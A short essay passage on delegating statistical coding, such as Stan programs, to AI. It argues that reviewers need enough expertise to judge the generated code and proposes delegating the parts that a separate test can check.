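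Nobody who defends delegation in these discussions proposes to use the output unread, but people who delegate the coding may not be able to judge it. Carpenter can review an AI's Stan program because he helped to create Stan. A student who has never written a likelihood may not know that the second number in `normal(mu, 4)` is a standard deviation, and nobody in either discussion offers data on whether people learn such things by reviewing an AI's code. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to start by delegating the parts that a separate test can check, such as translation and plotting, and to have a person write or closely review the specification and the generator.
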